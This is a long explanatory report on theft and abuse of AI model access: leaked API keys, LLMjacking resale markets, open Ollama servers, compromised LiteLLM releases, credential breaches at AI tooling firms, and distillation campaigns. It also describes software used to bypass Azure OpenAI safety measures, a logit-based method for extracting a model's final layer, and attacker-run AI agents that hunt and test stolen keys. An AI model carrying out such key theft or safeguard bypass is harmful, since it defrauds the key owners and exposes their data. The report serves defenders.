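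By default, a key worked with every API enabled in its project, so once someone enabled Gemini in an old project, the public map key also gave access to Gemini. Anyone who copied the key from the web page could then use Gemini at the company's expense and read files the company had uploaded to it. Google did not warn developers that their keys had gained this access.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this access. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's own keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The true number must have been higher, because the search could not cover phone apps or pages missing from the archive.

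Truffle Security reported this to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the keys were working as intended, but it reconsidered after receiving examples from its own websites. On 2 December it reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys, and within two weeks it had begun blocking them from Gemini. Google took longer to change the underlying design. According to Truffle Security, it began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026 and also required developers to choose at least one API for each new key created in its cloud console. In June, almost seven months after the report, it started rejecting unrestricted keys as part of its move to auth keys.

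Some developers had received very large bills by then. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes a team of three in Mexico who normally paid Google about $180 a month. On 11 and 12 February, someone used their key to run up $82,314.44 in charges. When the developers asked for relief, Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. The team feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

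It is unclear how the thief got this key. Truffle Security mentions the case alongside keys copied from web pages. Some people online claimed that the team had put the key in a public code repository, but the team disputed this. Google's position is fair when a customer publishes a secret by accident, but much harder to defend when a customer published a map key because Google said it was safe.

### Who buys stolen access

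Security researchers first documented LLMjacking in mid-2024. By that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, from the cloud security company Sysdig, put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day. Sysdig found that some thieves wanted to use a model for free, while others sold access to people banned by providers or to buyers in sanctioned countries. A request sent with a stolen key appears to come from the victim, so a ban on the buyer doesn't block it.

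By late 2026 the trade had become more specialised. On 2 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response business, published a report on it, drawing on cases in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. According to Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, they found that some criminals break into companies, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool and resell stolen access. The mixer passes a buyer's prompt to the model under a victim's credentials and returns the answer.

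*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that one service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single company. David identifies the service as Jet Night, which Google believes runs on stolen keys. A reseller that paid for its own model use would have to sell more than 16,600 monthly subscriptions at $60 to cover $1 million in costs.

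Some of this trade takes place outside criminal forums. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found advertisements for "transfer stations" on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy credits anonymously and can spend them on several companies' models. Many of these services run on the same few open-source programs, which manage credentials, billing and the choice of model, so a new seller doesn't have to write much software. Unit 42 calls this a grey market, and a customer may have no way to tell whether the access is stolen.

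#### Companies that never bought AI

A company can be a victim even if it does not use AI. In several of Google's cases, the attackers switched on model services that the company had never activated. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that attackers most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a service account key or a GitHub token. If the credential has enough permissions, an attacker can use it to turn on any service the cloud company sells.

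Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, recounts a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker had a long-term access key, but the cloud service at first refused access to its AI models. The attacker then obtained wider permissions and completed the remaining steps for model access through the company's administrative console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, before the service slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, which suggested to CrowdStrike that many came from a reseller's customers. The service's permission check failed to keep the attacker out because the attacker could get the key's permissions changed.

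CrowdStrike also found that techniques for gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the MITRE ATLAS techniques it observed in the year to June 2026. ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so the figure leaves out most cyberattacks, and it counts techniques rather than victims or money. It does support Google's view that stealing access to AI models is now common.

Google expects criminals to start preferring LLMjacking to cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, is also worried about what the buyers do with the models. He told Sugue that locking down access would help protect everyone from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

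#### Tokens that users hand over

Attackers tricked some victims into giving them access. The Hacker News describes a group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, that set up a page resembling an application form for a community of model users. Through the page, the group sent people to the real model service and asked them to paste in their session data, which included a live access token. The group could use the token without a password or a second login step.

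Google recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login method that does not work on a fake site. It would not have helped these users, because they had already logged in to the real site. A short-lived token, or one tied to a private key on the user's own computer, would have limited the damage.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Thieves can also use a customer's account to produce abusive material. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites and used them to access the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December.

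Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants combined stolen keys with software built to bypass the service's safety measures, then made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. By then Microsoft had identified four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its accusations included computer fraud, racketeering and trespass. Three of the unnamed users appeared to have gained access without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

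The group was organised much like the sellers Google later described. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Members began to blame one another, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers with accusations.

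Microsoft considers this reaction a sign that lawsuits deter such groups. The case disrupted one network, but Google was still describing a growing market 20 months after Microsoft named the defendants. Legal action is also slow. Microsoft filed the case about five months after discovering the misuse, while a provider can cancel a stolen key in seconds. The customers could have avoided the problem by switching off key access and using short-lived Entra ID tokens.

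### What would have limited the losses

#### Spending caps

If a thief would spend *r* dollars a day without a cap, and the daily cap is *c* dollars, the loss over *d* days is *d* times the smaller of *r* and *c*. The table applies this formula to METR over 21 days and to the Mexican developers over two days. It assumes that the thief spent the same amount each day and that the owner's usage did not count towards the cap.

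| Daily cap | METR's loss | The Mexican developers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $82,314 |
| $30,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| $5,000 | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $21,000 | $2,000 |
| $200 | $4,200 | $400 |

The Mexican developers normally spent about $6 a day. A daily cap of $200 would have let their business grow more than thirtyfold and limited the theft to roughly two months' usual spending.

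METR would have found it harder to choose a cap. Its evaluations use so many tokens that an extra $28,600 a day went unnoticed, so a cap low enough to stop the thief might also have stopped the evaluations. A separate key for the researcher's agents, capped at $1,000 a day, would have solved this and limited spending on that key to at most $21,000 over the three weeks, 3.5% of the actual amount. But the developer did not offer such a cap for free credits. Developers that give away credits should offer one, since the recipient has no bill to warn it of a theft.

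Some people object that hard caps can cut off a legitimate service. A commenter on Maruccia's article pointed out that a jump like the Mexican team's might be a prototype going live. Another suggested that the provider could pause the service and ask the customer to confirm, as a credit card company would. That would suit a three-person team, but a large shop whose customer service stopped on its busiest day might lose more from the pause than from a theft. Leon warns that a thief could also shut down the owner's service by using up the owner's Gemini quota.

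The objection is a good reason not to set one low cap for a whole company. It is weaker against caps on individual keys, because a thief who uses up a test key's allowance doesn't affect the service customers use. For the key behind that service, a company can set an alert at about twice normal spending, set the cap much higher, and raise both before a launch. The cap should still be lower than the largest bill the company could survive, because a bill like the one the Mexican developers received is worse than almost any outage.

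A cap is less useful if the attacker controls the account. Google found one attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page. A limit on each service account would not have stopped this, so the company also needs a limit on total spending that everyday credentials cannot change. A company that uses no AI can block model services entirely. Google advises organisations to treat any unauthorised activation of such a service as a critical security incident.

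#### Alerts

An alert saves money only if someone acts on it. At METR's average rate of loss, a response within a day would have limited the loss to about $28,600, 95% less than it was. The Mexican developers were losing about $1,715 an hour, so an alert sent at midnight and left unanswered until 9 a.m. would have cost them another $15,400. In one of Google's cases, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. A small company with nobody on call therefore needs a cap more than METR did.

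Total spending is also a poor signal for an organisation with irregular usage. Shivam lists other signs, such as unfamiliar models or regions and activity outside working hours. METR could also compare each key's usage with the evaluations it had planned, which is roughly how it eventually discovered the theft.

Thieves often test a credential before they use it heavily. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines tools that check whether stolen Amazon credentials work with Bedrock. The tools identify the account, list the available models and send a few small requests. These requests cost almost nothing, so they won't trigger a spending alert, but they appear in the logs. At a company that never uses Bedrock, a single such request justifies an investigation.

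A company can also plant decoy credentials that grant no useful access and raise an alarm when someone tries them. No legitimate program uses these decoys, so they avoid the false alarms that had made METR less attentive.

#### Secret scanning

Scanning software looks for keys in code, web pages and other places where they should not be. It would have been useful to Microsoft's customers, whose keys were on public websites. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a project that finds and reports such keys for the public. Tens of thousands of keys are exposed, and many never expire.

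Scanning would not have found METR's key, which was on a private server until an agent revealed it. The map keys were easy to find, but a scanner based on Google's old advice would have treated them as harmless. Truffle Security's scanner, TruffleHog, therefore tests whether a Google key can currently access Gemini. A company has to repeat the test because the result may change whenever someone enables another API.

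#### Fast revocation

A thief will probably use a stolen key before its owner revokes it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes placing decoy Amazon credentials on servers built to attract attackers. One operator stole 53 of them over six days. On 29 August, the operator took 17 sets from one server and within ten seconds was trying them on the cheapest text-generating model in Bedrock.

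No engineer can respond that quickly, so limits on requests and spending have to contain the damage in the first minutes. How soon the key is revoked then determines whether the theft lasts an hour or three weeks. Automatic revocation is faster, but a company may hesitate to use it for a key its customers depend on. The risk is lower if the company already has a replacement key and has practised switching to it.

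The company also has to remove any access the thief has created since the theft. Some of the attackers in Google's report used a stolen cloud credential to generate new keys, which would keep working after the company cancelled the original.

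## Open model servers and shared gateways: Ollama, LiteLLM and Comet

An organisation that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers doesn't need a provider's API key. It does have to make the checks that OpenAI or Anthropic would otherwise make, and many server owners make none. Other organisations buy access from the large providers but store all their keys in one shared service, so an intruder who breaks into it can take them all.

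### Ollama's open servers

Ollama is a free program for running openly available models on a laptop or server. Other programs send prompts to the model through Ollama's API, which does not authenticate callers. This is reasonably safe by default, because Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. But if someone changes a setting so that a colleague's machine can connect, any computer that can reach Ollama can use it without a login. The version packaged for Docker, a system for running software in isolated containers, listens on every address inside its container, so whether strangers can connect depends on the owner's network settings.

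Ollama's API has no authorisation either, so anyone who can query a model through it can also download and delete models.

In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported about 175,000 reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. The total counts every distinct server that answered scans over 293 days, so fewer were probably open on any one day. A home computer whose internet address changes may be counted several times. The companies could not tell from the scans how many servers had been misused or whether they held anything worth stealing.

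Some of these servers did hold secrets. CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in how Ollama read model files, let callers read parts of the server's memory without logging in. That memory could contain other users' prompts, the instructions an app gives its model, and API keys for outside services. Someone who ran a free model on an open server could therefore have their key to a paid model stolen. Ollama has fixed the flaw, but an updated server without a login still accepts requests from anyone who can reach it.

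The owner of an Ollama server may not notice that strangers are using it. Ollama doesn't charge per request, so the only sign may be a slow machine or a busy GPU. METR, too, had no bill from which it could have discovered the theft it suffered.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Criminals were already searching for open servers when SentinelOne and Censys published their count. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a three-stage campaign that the security company Pillar Security recorded in December 2025 and January 2026.

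Bots first searched the internet for model servers that answered without a login. Computers linked to a resale site then tested these servers, usually two to eight hours after a public scan. They tried placeholder keys like those in programming examples, listed the available models and checked the quality of the answers. The site then sold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers.

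Placeholder keys matter to defenders because they make a connection look authenticated when the server has not checked anything. Much software for calling models requires a key, so a developer may set up a private server that accepts any text in that field.

Pillar counted the attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever connects to them. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. A session is one visit to a decoy, so a single bot could account for thousands of them. The decoys weren't companies' real servers, so the count also doesn't measure how many companies lost money.

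It is also unclear how many of the 35,000 sessions belonged to this campaign. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a different group. That group was looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. An open MCP server may let a stranger read files or query a database, which could harm its owner far more than the theft of computing time.

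The honeypots do give good evidence of how quickly attempts begin. Cohen and Fogel found that they began within hours of a server appearing in the results of a public scanning service. If a developer opens a test server on Friday and plans to add a login on Monday, attempts will probably begin before the login is in place.

### Closing an open server

If only one computer needs the model, the simplest protection is to keep Ollama's default setting, which blocks connections from other computers. This requires no setup and does not rely on a password.

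If other machines need access, the owner can put a gateway in front of Ollama that authenticates each caller, and a firewall that blocks every route around the gateway. Without the firewall, callers could bypass authentication by connecting to Ollama directly. The owner should then test the setup by trying to connect from outside the network without a credential.

Limits on the number of requests help less than they seem to, because a caller can give many false program names. The operator who stole decoy Amazon credentials in September used between 43 and 473 of them in each run, according to hrbrmstr. Many were the names of AI companies' own web crawlers. A server that counts requests separately for each program name would have recorded many visitors making a few requests each. Authentication rejects a caller without a valid credential, whatever name the caller gives.

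### How a gateway turns one key into several

Suppose the law firm now uses Claude to summarise contracts, an OpenAI model for research and Gemini for translation. It could give each tool its own provider keys, or it could run LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives all three models a single API.

LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials* explains how an administrator can enter each provider's key once and use it for several models. *Virtual Keys* describes how the administrator can also use the gateway's own master key to create further keys, called virtual keys, for individual applications.

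When the contract tool sends a request, it attaches its virtual key and names a model. The gateway looks up the virtual key in its database and checks whether the key may use that model and has money left in its budget. It then retrieves the stored key for the model's provider and forwards the request with that key. When the answer comes back, the gateway records the cost against the virtual key and passes the answer to the tool. One virtual key can give the tool access to several providers through the gateway, but none of them would accept that key directly.

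Provider keys are harder for a gateway to protect than virtual keys. The gateway only has to recognise a virtual key, so it can store a hash of it, but it has to send the original provider key with every request and so must be able to recover it. LiteLLM encrypts provider keys in its database with a separate encryption key if the administrator has set one, and with the master key otherwise.

Encrypting the provider keys protects them from a thief who copies only the database, but much less from an intruder inside the gateway. In August, Microsoft (2026) described an intruder who had run commands on a customer's LiteLLM gateway, probably by exploiting flaws in the software. The intruder took the master key and the database's address and password from the running program's settings, then copied the records of models and virtual keys. If that gateway had no separate encryption key, the intruder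 had what was needed to decrypt the provider keys.

### LiteLLM in March: a bad package

Attackers can also reach many gateways at once by tampering with the software that gateway owners install. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

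LiteLLM traced the problem to Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM believes they used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM's packages. PyPI checked only that the uploader had a valid credential, so the attackers could publish packages without changing LiteLLM's source code or going through its release process.

The packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, was the first to report them to PyPI. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), LiteLLM's own account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the maintainer's account. A company that checked only the project's own page could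 have missed the warning.

Customers' safety depended mostly on how they installed LiteLLM. Anyone who requested the newest version during those 40 minutes could have received a malicious one. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because it specifies the exact version of each package it includes. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, since other AI tools install it automatically. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, linked a data breach to the malicious March packages.

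LiteLLM responded by rebuilding its release process and signing its Docker images. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found no tampering.

### LiteLLM in October: a bad package with a good signature

Seven months later, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a file containing an administrative key in a public code repository. Staff deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

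On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the key to enter an internal system where AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The system held a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. A credential limited to the repositories the agents worked on would have given the attacker far less access. The attacker used the owner's access to collect two engineers' credentials and search other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

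LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from an account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's credential to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang admits that the stricter rule might not have helped, because an attacker with the owner's credential could have switched it off.

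The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The LiteLLM team noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had PyPI block it by 13:23, but didn't remove the Docker images until 14:20 because it had to wake the people with access. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that several general Docker tags, including "latest", pointed to infected images during that time. Customers who used the official image, which had protected them in March, could therefore be infected. The malware also stole provider keys from the gateway's database.

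Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the cloud security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. One company's build system may download a package many times a day, so this figure is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attackers had stolen working Amazon credentials and were testing which AI models each account could use. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

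#### What verification can catch

A customer who checked the October release's signature would have found it valid, because LiteLLM's own system had made it. In November, LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, which removed one secret that an attacker could steal. That change alone would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker controlled the signing system.

Comparing the package with the official source code might have caught both attacks, because in March the attackers bypassed the source code and in October they built the release from a lookalike copy. Few customers have time to do this for every package they install, so the job is better suited to PyPI, a security company or LiteLLM itself.

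Waiting before installing a new release takes less effort. A customer who installed only releases at least three days old would have avoided both attacks, since each bad version was available for less than three hours. But urgent fixes would also arrive three days late. LiteLLM had one such fix in spring 2026, for a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. An attacker could send a specially written "key" that made the database run a command. A sensible rule is to wait by default and make an exception for a named security fix, after someone has confirmed it through a second source.

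### Braintrust: keys in a testing service

Companies also give their provider keys to services that test and monitor AI applications, such as Braintrust. On 4 May 2026, Braintrust learned that hackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' provider keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company warned customers the next day and advised all of them to replace any organisation-wide keys they had stored with it.

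Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer. Three others had seen suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. These numbers may be too low, because they depend on customers noticing and reporting misuse, and a thief who spent slowly might have gone unnoticed.

Replacing a key means deleting it from Braintrust's settings and revoking it at OpenAI, Anthropic or whichever company issued it. Deleting it removes only Braintrust's copy, so a stolen copy works until the customer revokes the key. Revoking is easier if only Braintrust uses the key, because revoking a shared key also cuts off any other product that uses it.

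Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse". Another case followed in October, when OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, disclosed a breach of its online console. The company estimated that the breach affected 1.4% of users, according to *OpenCode Breach Puts OpenAI, Anthropic API Keys at Risk* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

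### Comet: an idle account and 29 keys

Comet makes Opik, a platform on which one model can grade another's answers. Opik stores API keys for the grading models' providers so that it can call those models. Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used Opik to obtain 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, explains that the intruder got in with an API key belonging to an inactive account. The key had no administrator rights and could not open customers' workspaces, but it could open a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. The intruder then used a flaw in Opik's provider settings to gain further access. Comet says it found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' data or keys.

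Opik's settings page hid each provider key once a user had saved it, but the page also held the address where Opik sent the key. A user who could change that address without re-entering the saved key could make Opik send the key to a server of their choice. Comet has not published exactly what the intruder did, but its fix addresses this weakness. Opik now requires users to re-enter the key whenever they change a provider's address, and it restricts which addresses it will contact.

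Opik verified that the intruder's key was valid, but Comet had not checked whether anyone still needed the account. Disabling accounts after 90 days without use might have shut the intruder out. Comet also had no alert for unusual changes to provider settings. It learned of the intrusion from an AI provider that had noticed strange activity, and has since added its own monitoring.

Customers who run Opik themselves need to do more than update it. According to Brinsa, a standard installation has no login and treats anyone who can connect as an authorised user. The update adds the rule about re-entering keys, but on these installations the owner has to turn on the limit on addresses. Leaving it off is useful to a customer whose models run inside its own network, as Brinsa notes, but it is a poor default for software with no login.

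### AI agents that hunt for keys

By late 2026 attackers had automated the search for gateways. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, described the evidence in November. From 3 October to 5 November, Amazon made some of its decoy servers imitate APIs for AI models. Attackers connected their AI agents to these decoys, apparently mistaking them for working models. An agent sends its instructions and notes to its model with each request, so Amazon received a record of the attackers' work.

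Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes agents that searched the open internet for gateways and other AI tools, took the provider keys stored in them, tested the keys and put the working ones in a shared pool. Some of the stolen keys then paid for the models that ran the agents.

The agents graded a possible lead as level 1 and a working key as level 2. Level 3 required something of value, such as readable data or a balance to spend. The attackers gave low value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because most owners would have revoked them by then, but LiteLLM's administrative key still worked after 136 days.

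Many of the weaknesses on the agents' list were ordinary ones, such as default administrator passwords, management pages without a login and unfinished installations. A company can fix these in an afternoon. If strangers could have reached its gateway before then, it should also replace the provider keys, because adding a login does not cancel keys that were already stolen.

The records mention hundreds of targets, but they come from the attackers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that no victim's investigation has confirmed them. An AI agent can also record a success that did not happen. The records are therefore better evidence of what the attackers looked for than of how much they stole.

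The agents ran on ARTEX, a free program for testing security. Its developer has removed the original, but copies still circulate, so the method is unlikely to disappear. Arete, which helps companies respond to cyberattacks, was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running ARTEX, and the FBI issued a notice about the program on 13 November.

### Protecting stored keys

A service that holds provider keys should let users save or replace a key but never read it back. This prevents an employee, or a thief with an employee's password, from copying keys off a settings page. Comet's case shows that the service must also tie each key to a fixed destination. Otherwise, a user who cannot read the key may still be able to make the service send it elsewhere.

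Both rules fail if an intruder can change the software that enforces them. Microsoft found a case in which an intruder altered RAGFlow, a program that retrieves documents for AI models, so that it copied each new provider key as an administrator typed it in. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a separate, managed store instead of the program's own settings. A gateway still has to fetch keys from the store, but the store can record each request and refuse unusual ones.

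Limits on outgoing connections can contain an intruder who gets past these defences. A gateway needs to reach only its database, its key store and a few providers, so a firewall can block everything else. In March, the stolen secrets went to an address that no LiteLLM gateway had reason to contact. The firewall has to be outside the gateway, because an intruder who controls the gateway could otherwise switch it off. In the case Microsoft described, the malware tried three programs for sending data out, so removing one would not have been enough.

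The malicious LiteLLM packages could run on a developer's laptop too, where limiting outgoing connections is less practical because the laptop may need to contact thousands of addresses. These limits also don't stop an intruder inside the gateway from using the provider keys, since those requests go to approved addresses.

The best protection is to avoid permanent keys. A gateway that runs on a large cloud platform can use workload identity federation to get short-lived tokens from providers that support it. The October malware also requested temporary credentials from cloud machines, so an intruder could still steal some, but they would expire, probably within hours.

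### Is a shared gateway worth the risk?

A company with 20 applications that each use models from three providers needs up to 60 provider keys without a gateway. A gateway reduces that to three provider keys, plus 20 virtual keys for the applications.

| Event | Separate provider keys | Shared gateway |
|---|---|---|
| One application leaks its credentials | The thief gets three provider keys that work from anywhere | The thief gets one virtual key, which works only through the gateway and within its budget |
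| The company wants to cut off one application | It cancels three keys at three providers | It cancels one virtual key |
| Staff investigate unusual spending | They combine three providers' records | They start with one log |
| An intruder takes control of the service holding the keys | The intruder gets one application's keys | The intruder gets the keys behind all 20 applications |
| The service stops working | One application loses its models | All 20 lose their models |

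A rough calculation shows when the gateway reduces losses from theft. Let *p* be the yearly chance that an application leaks its keys, and *q* the yearly chance that an intruder takes over the gateway. Let *L* be the loss from one application's provider keys, and *c* the smaller loss from a virtual key with a budget. If a gateway takeover is as damaging as losing all 20 applications' provider keys, the expected yearly loss is 20*pL* without a gateway and 20*pc* + 20*qL* with one. The gateway lowers the expected loss when *q* is less than *p*(1 − *c*/*L*).

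The number of applications cancels out. If *c* is much smaller than *L*, the gateway only has to be somewhat harder to break into than the average application. A well-run gateway on a private network probably meets that standard, but one on the open internet with a default password probably doesn't, especially now that attackers search for gateways by name.

If *p* is 2%, *q* is 1%, *L* is $50,000 and *c* is $1,000, the company would expect to lose $20,000 a year without the gateway and $10,400 with it. But its largest possible loss from a single theft would rise from $50,000 to $1 million, which might matter more to a small company than the average loss.

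Spending limits at the providers change the comparison. If the company could limit each application's loss to $1,000 without a gateway, it would expect to lose only $400 a year, and a gateway with unlimited provider keys would increase that loss. If it also capped the total loss from the gateway's provider keys at $20,000, the expected loss with the gateway would be $600 a year. The gateway would then add $200 a year in expected theft, a small price for a single log and faster revocation.

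These sums leave out stolen data. A gateway handles every prompt and answer in readable form, and spending limits don't protect them. Its logs can also leak. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a fault that could copy callers' keys into spending records and monitoring tools, where people with access could read them. A company whose applications handle very different material, such as public marketing text and medical records, should run two gateways with separate keys and logs, even though it will then have two to update.

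## Copying a model through valid accounts: the distillation campaigns

A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers can open accounts, pay for them and send prompts, without stealing a key or breaching a gateway. Its requests pass authentication and authorisation, but neither check covers what the company later does with the answers on computers the provider can't see.

Several of the labs that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude should not have had accounts, because Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic, the labs got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts with valid credentials but false names.

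### What early attacks took from an API

Researchers were copying models through APIs long before ChatGPT. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the simple prediction services that companies such as Amazon then sold. A bank might send such a service a loan applicant's details and get back the probability that the applicant would repay. One common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Anyone who receives *p* can undo the conversion:

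ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The caller chose the inputs, so only the weights and the constant are unknown. Each answer gives one equation, so *d* + 1 suitably different requests are enough to solve for all the unknowns. A model with 20 inputs takes 21 requests. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 to copy a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service. If the service returned only its prediction, without the probability, copying took more requests but was still possible.

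Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Near the end of processing a prompt, a language model produces a list *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden width, which providers often keep secret. The model then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The product, *Wh*, contains a score for every possible next token.

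Suppose a caller puts the scores for *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix. That matrix equals *WH*, where *H* holds the *n* lists. Its rank, the number of columns that are not combinations of the others, can't exceed *d*, however many prompts the caller sends. In a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of two, the scores might be:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
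|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Token B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Token C | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Token D | 2 | −1 | 4 |

The third column is three times the first plus twice the second, so the rank is two, and further prompts would not raise it. In a real model, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches the hidden width, then stops. Rounding errors slightly obscure this limit, so researchers look for the point where the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, drop almost to zero. The same calculation also gives *W*, up to a change of coordinates.

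Carlini and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's older models had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the models' last layers for less than $20. OpenAI's API returned only a few token scores, but it also let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and combining these features was enough to carry out the attack. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the features much harder to combine.

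That remedy was cheap because few customers needed exact scores. Distillation needs only the text of the answers, which is what customers pay for.

### Three labs in February

In February 2026, Anthropic described distillation campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all three of them Chinese AI developers.

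The three companies also wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot sought similar skills, along with image analysis and computer control, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so it could use the grades as rewards in training. It also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

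The three totals add up to 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. A programmer whose coding tool calls Claude many times for each task could easily send that many in a month. A limit low enough to stop the average account in these campaigns would therefore stop many ordinary customers too.

Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account. Some accounts may have been used more heavily than that, and a per-account limit might have caught some of those. But the operators could have responded by spreading the same traffic over more accounts.

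### The larger campaigns of the summer

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, nine times the February total for all three labs. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen model. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of those accounts had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so banning one lab's supplier can disrupt another lab.

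Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. This gave them realistic prompts that they did not have to write. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who believed they were using its Kimi model. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, had included live credentials belonging to several Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded material that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

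This was a breach of confidentiality for the people whose data went to Anthropic. They had authenticated to the service they meant to use, and their connection to it may have been secure, but neither protects customers from a supplier that passes on their data.

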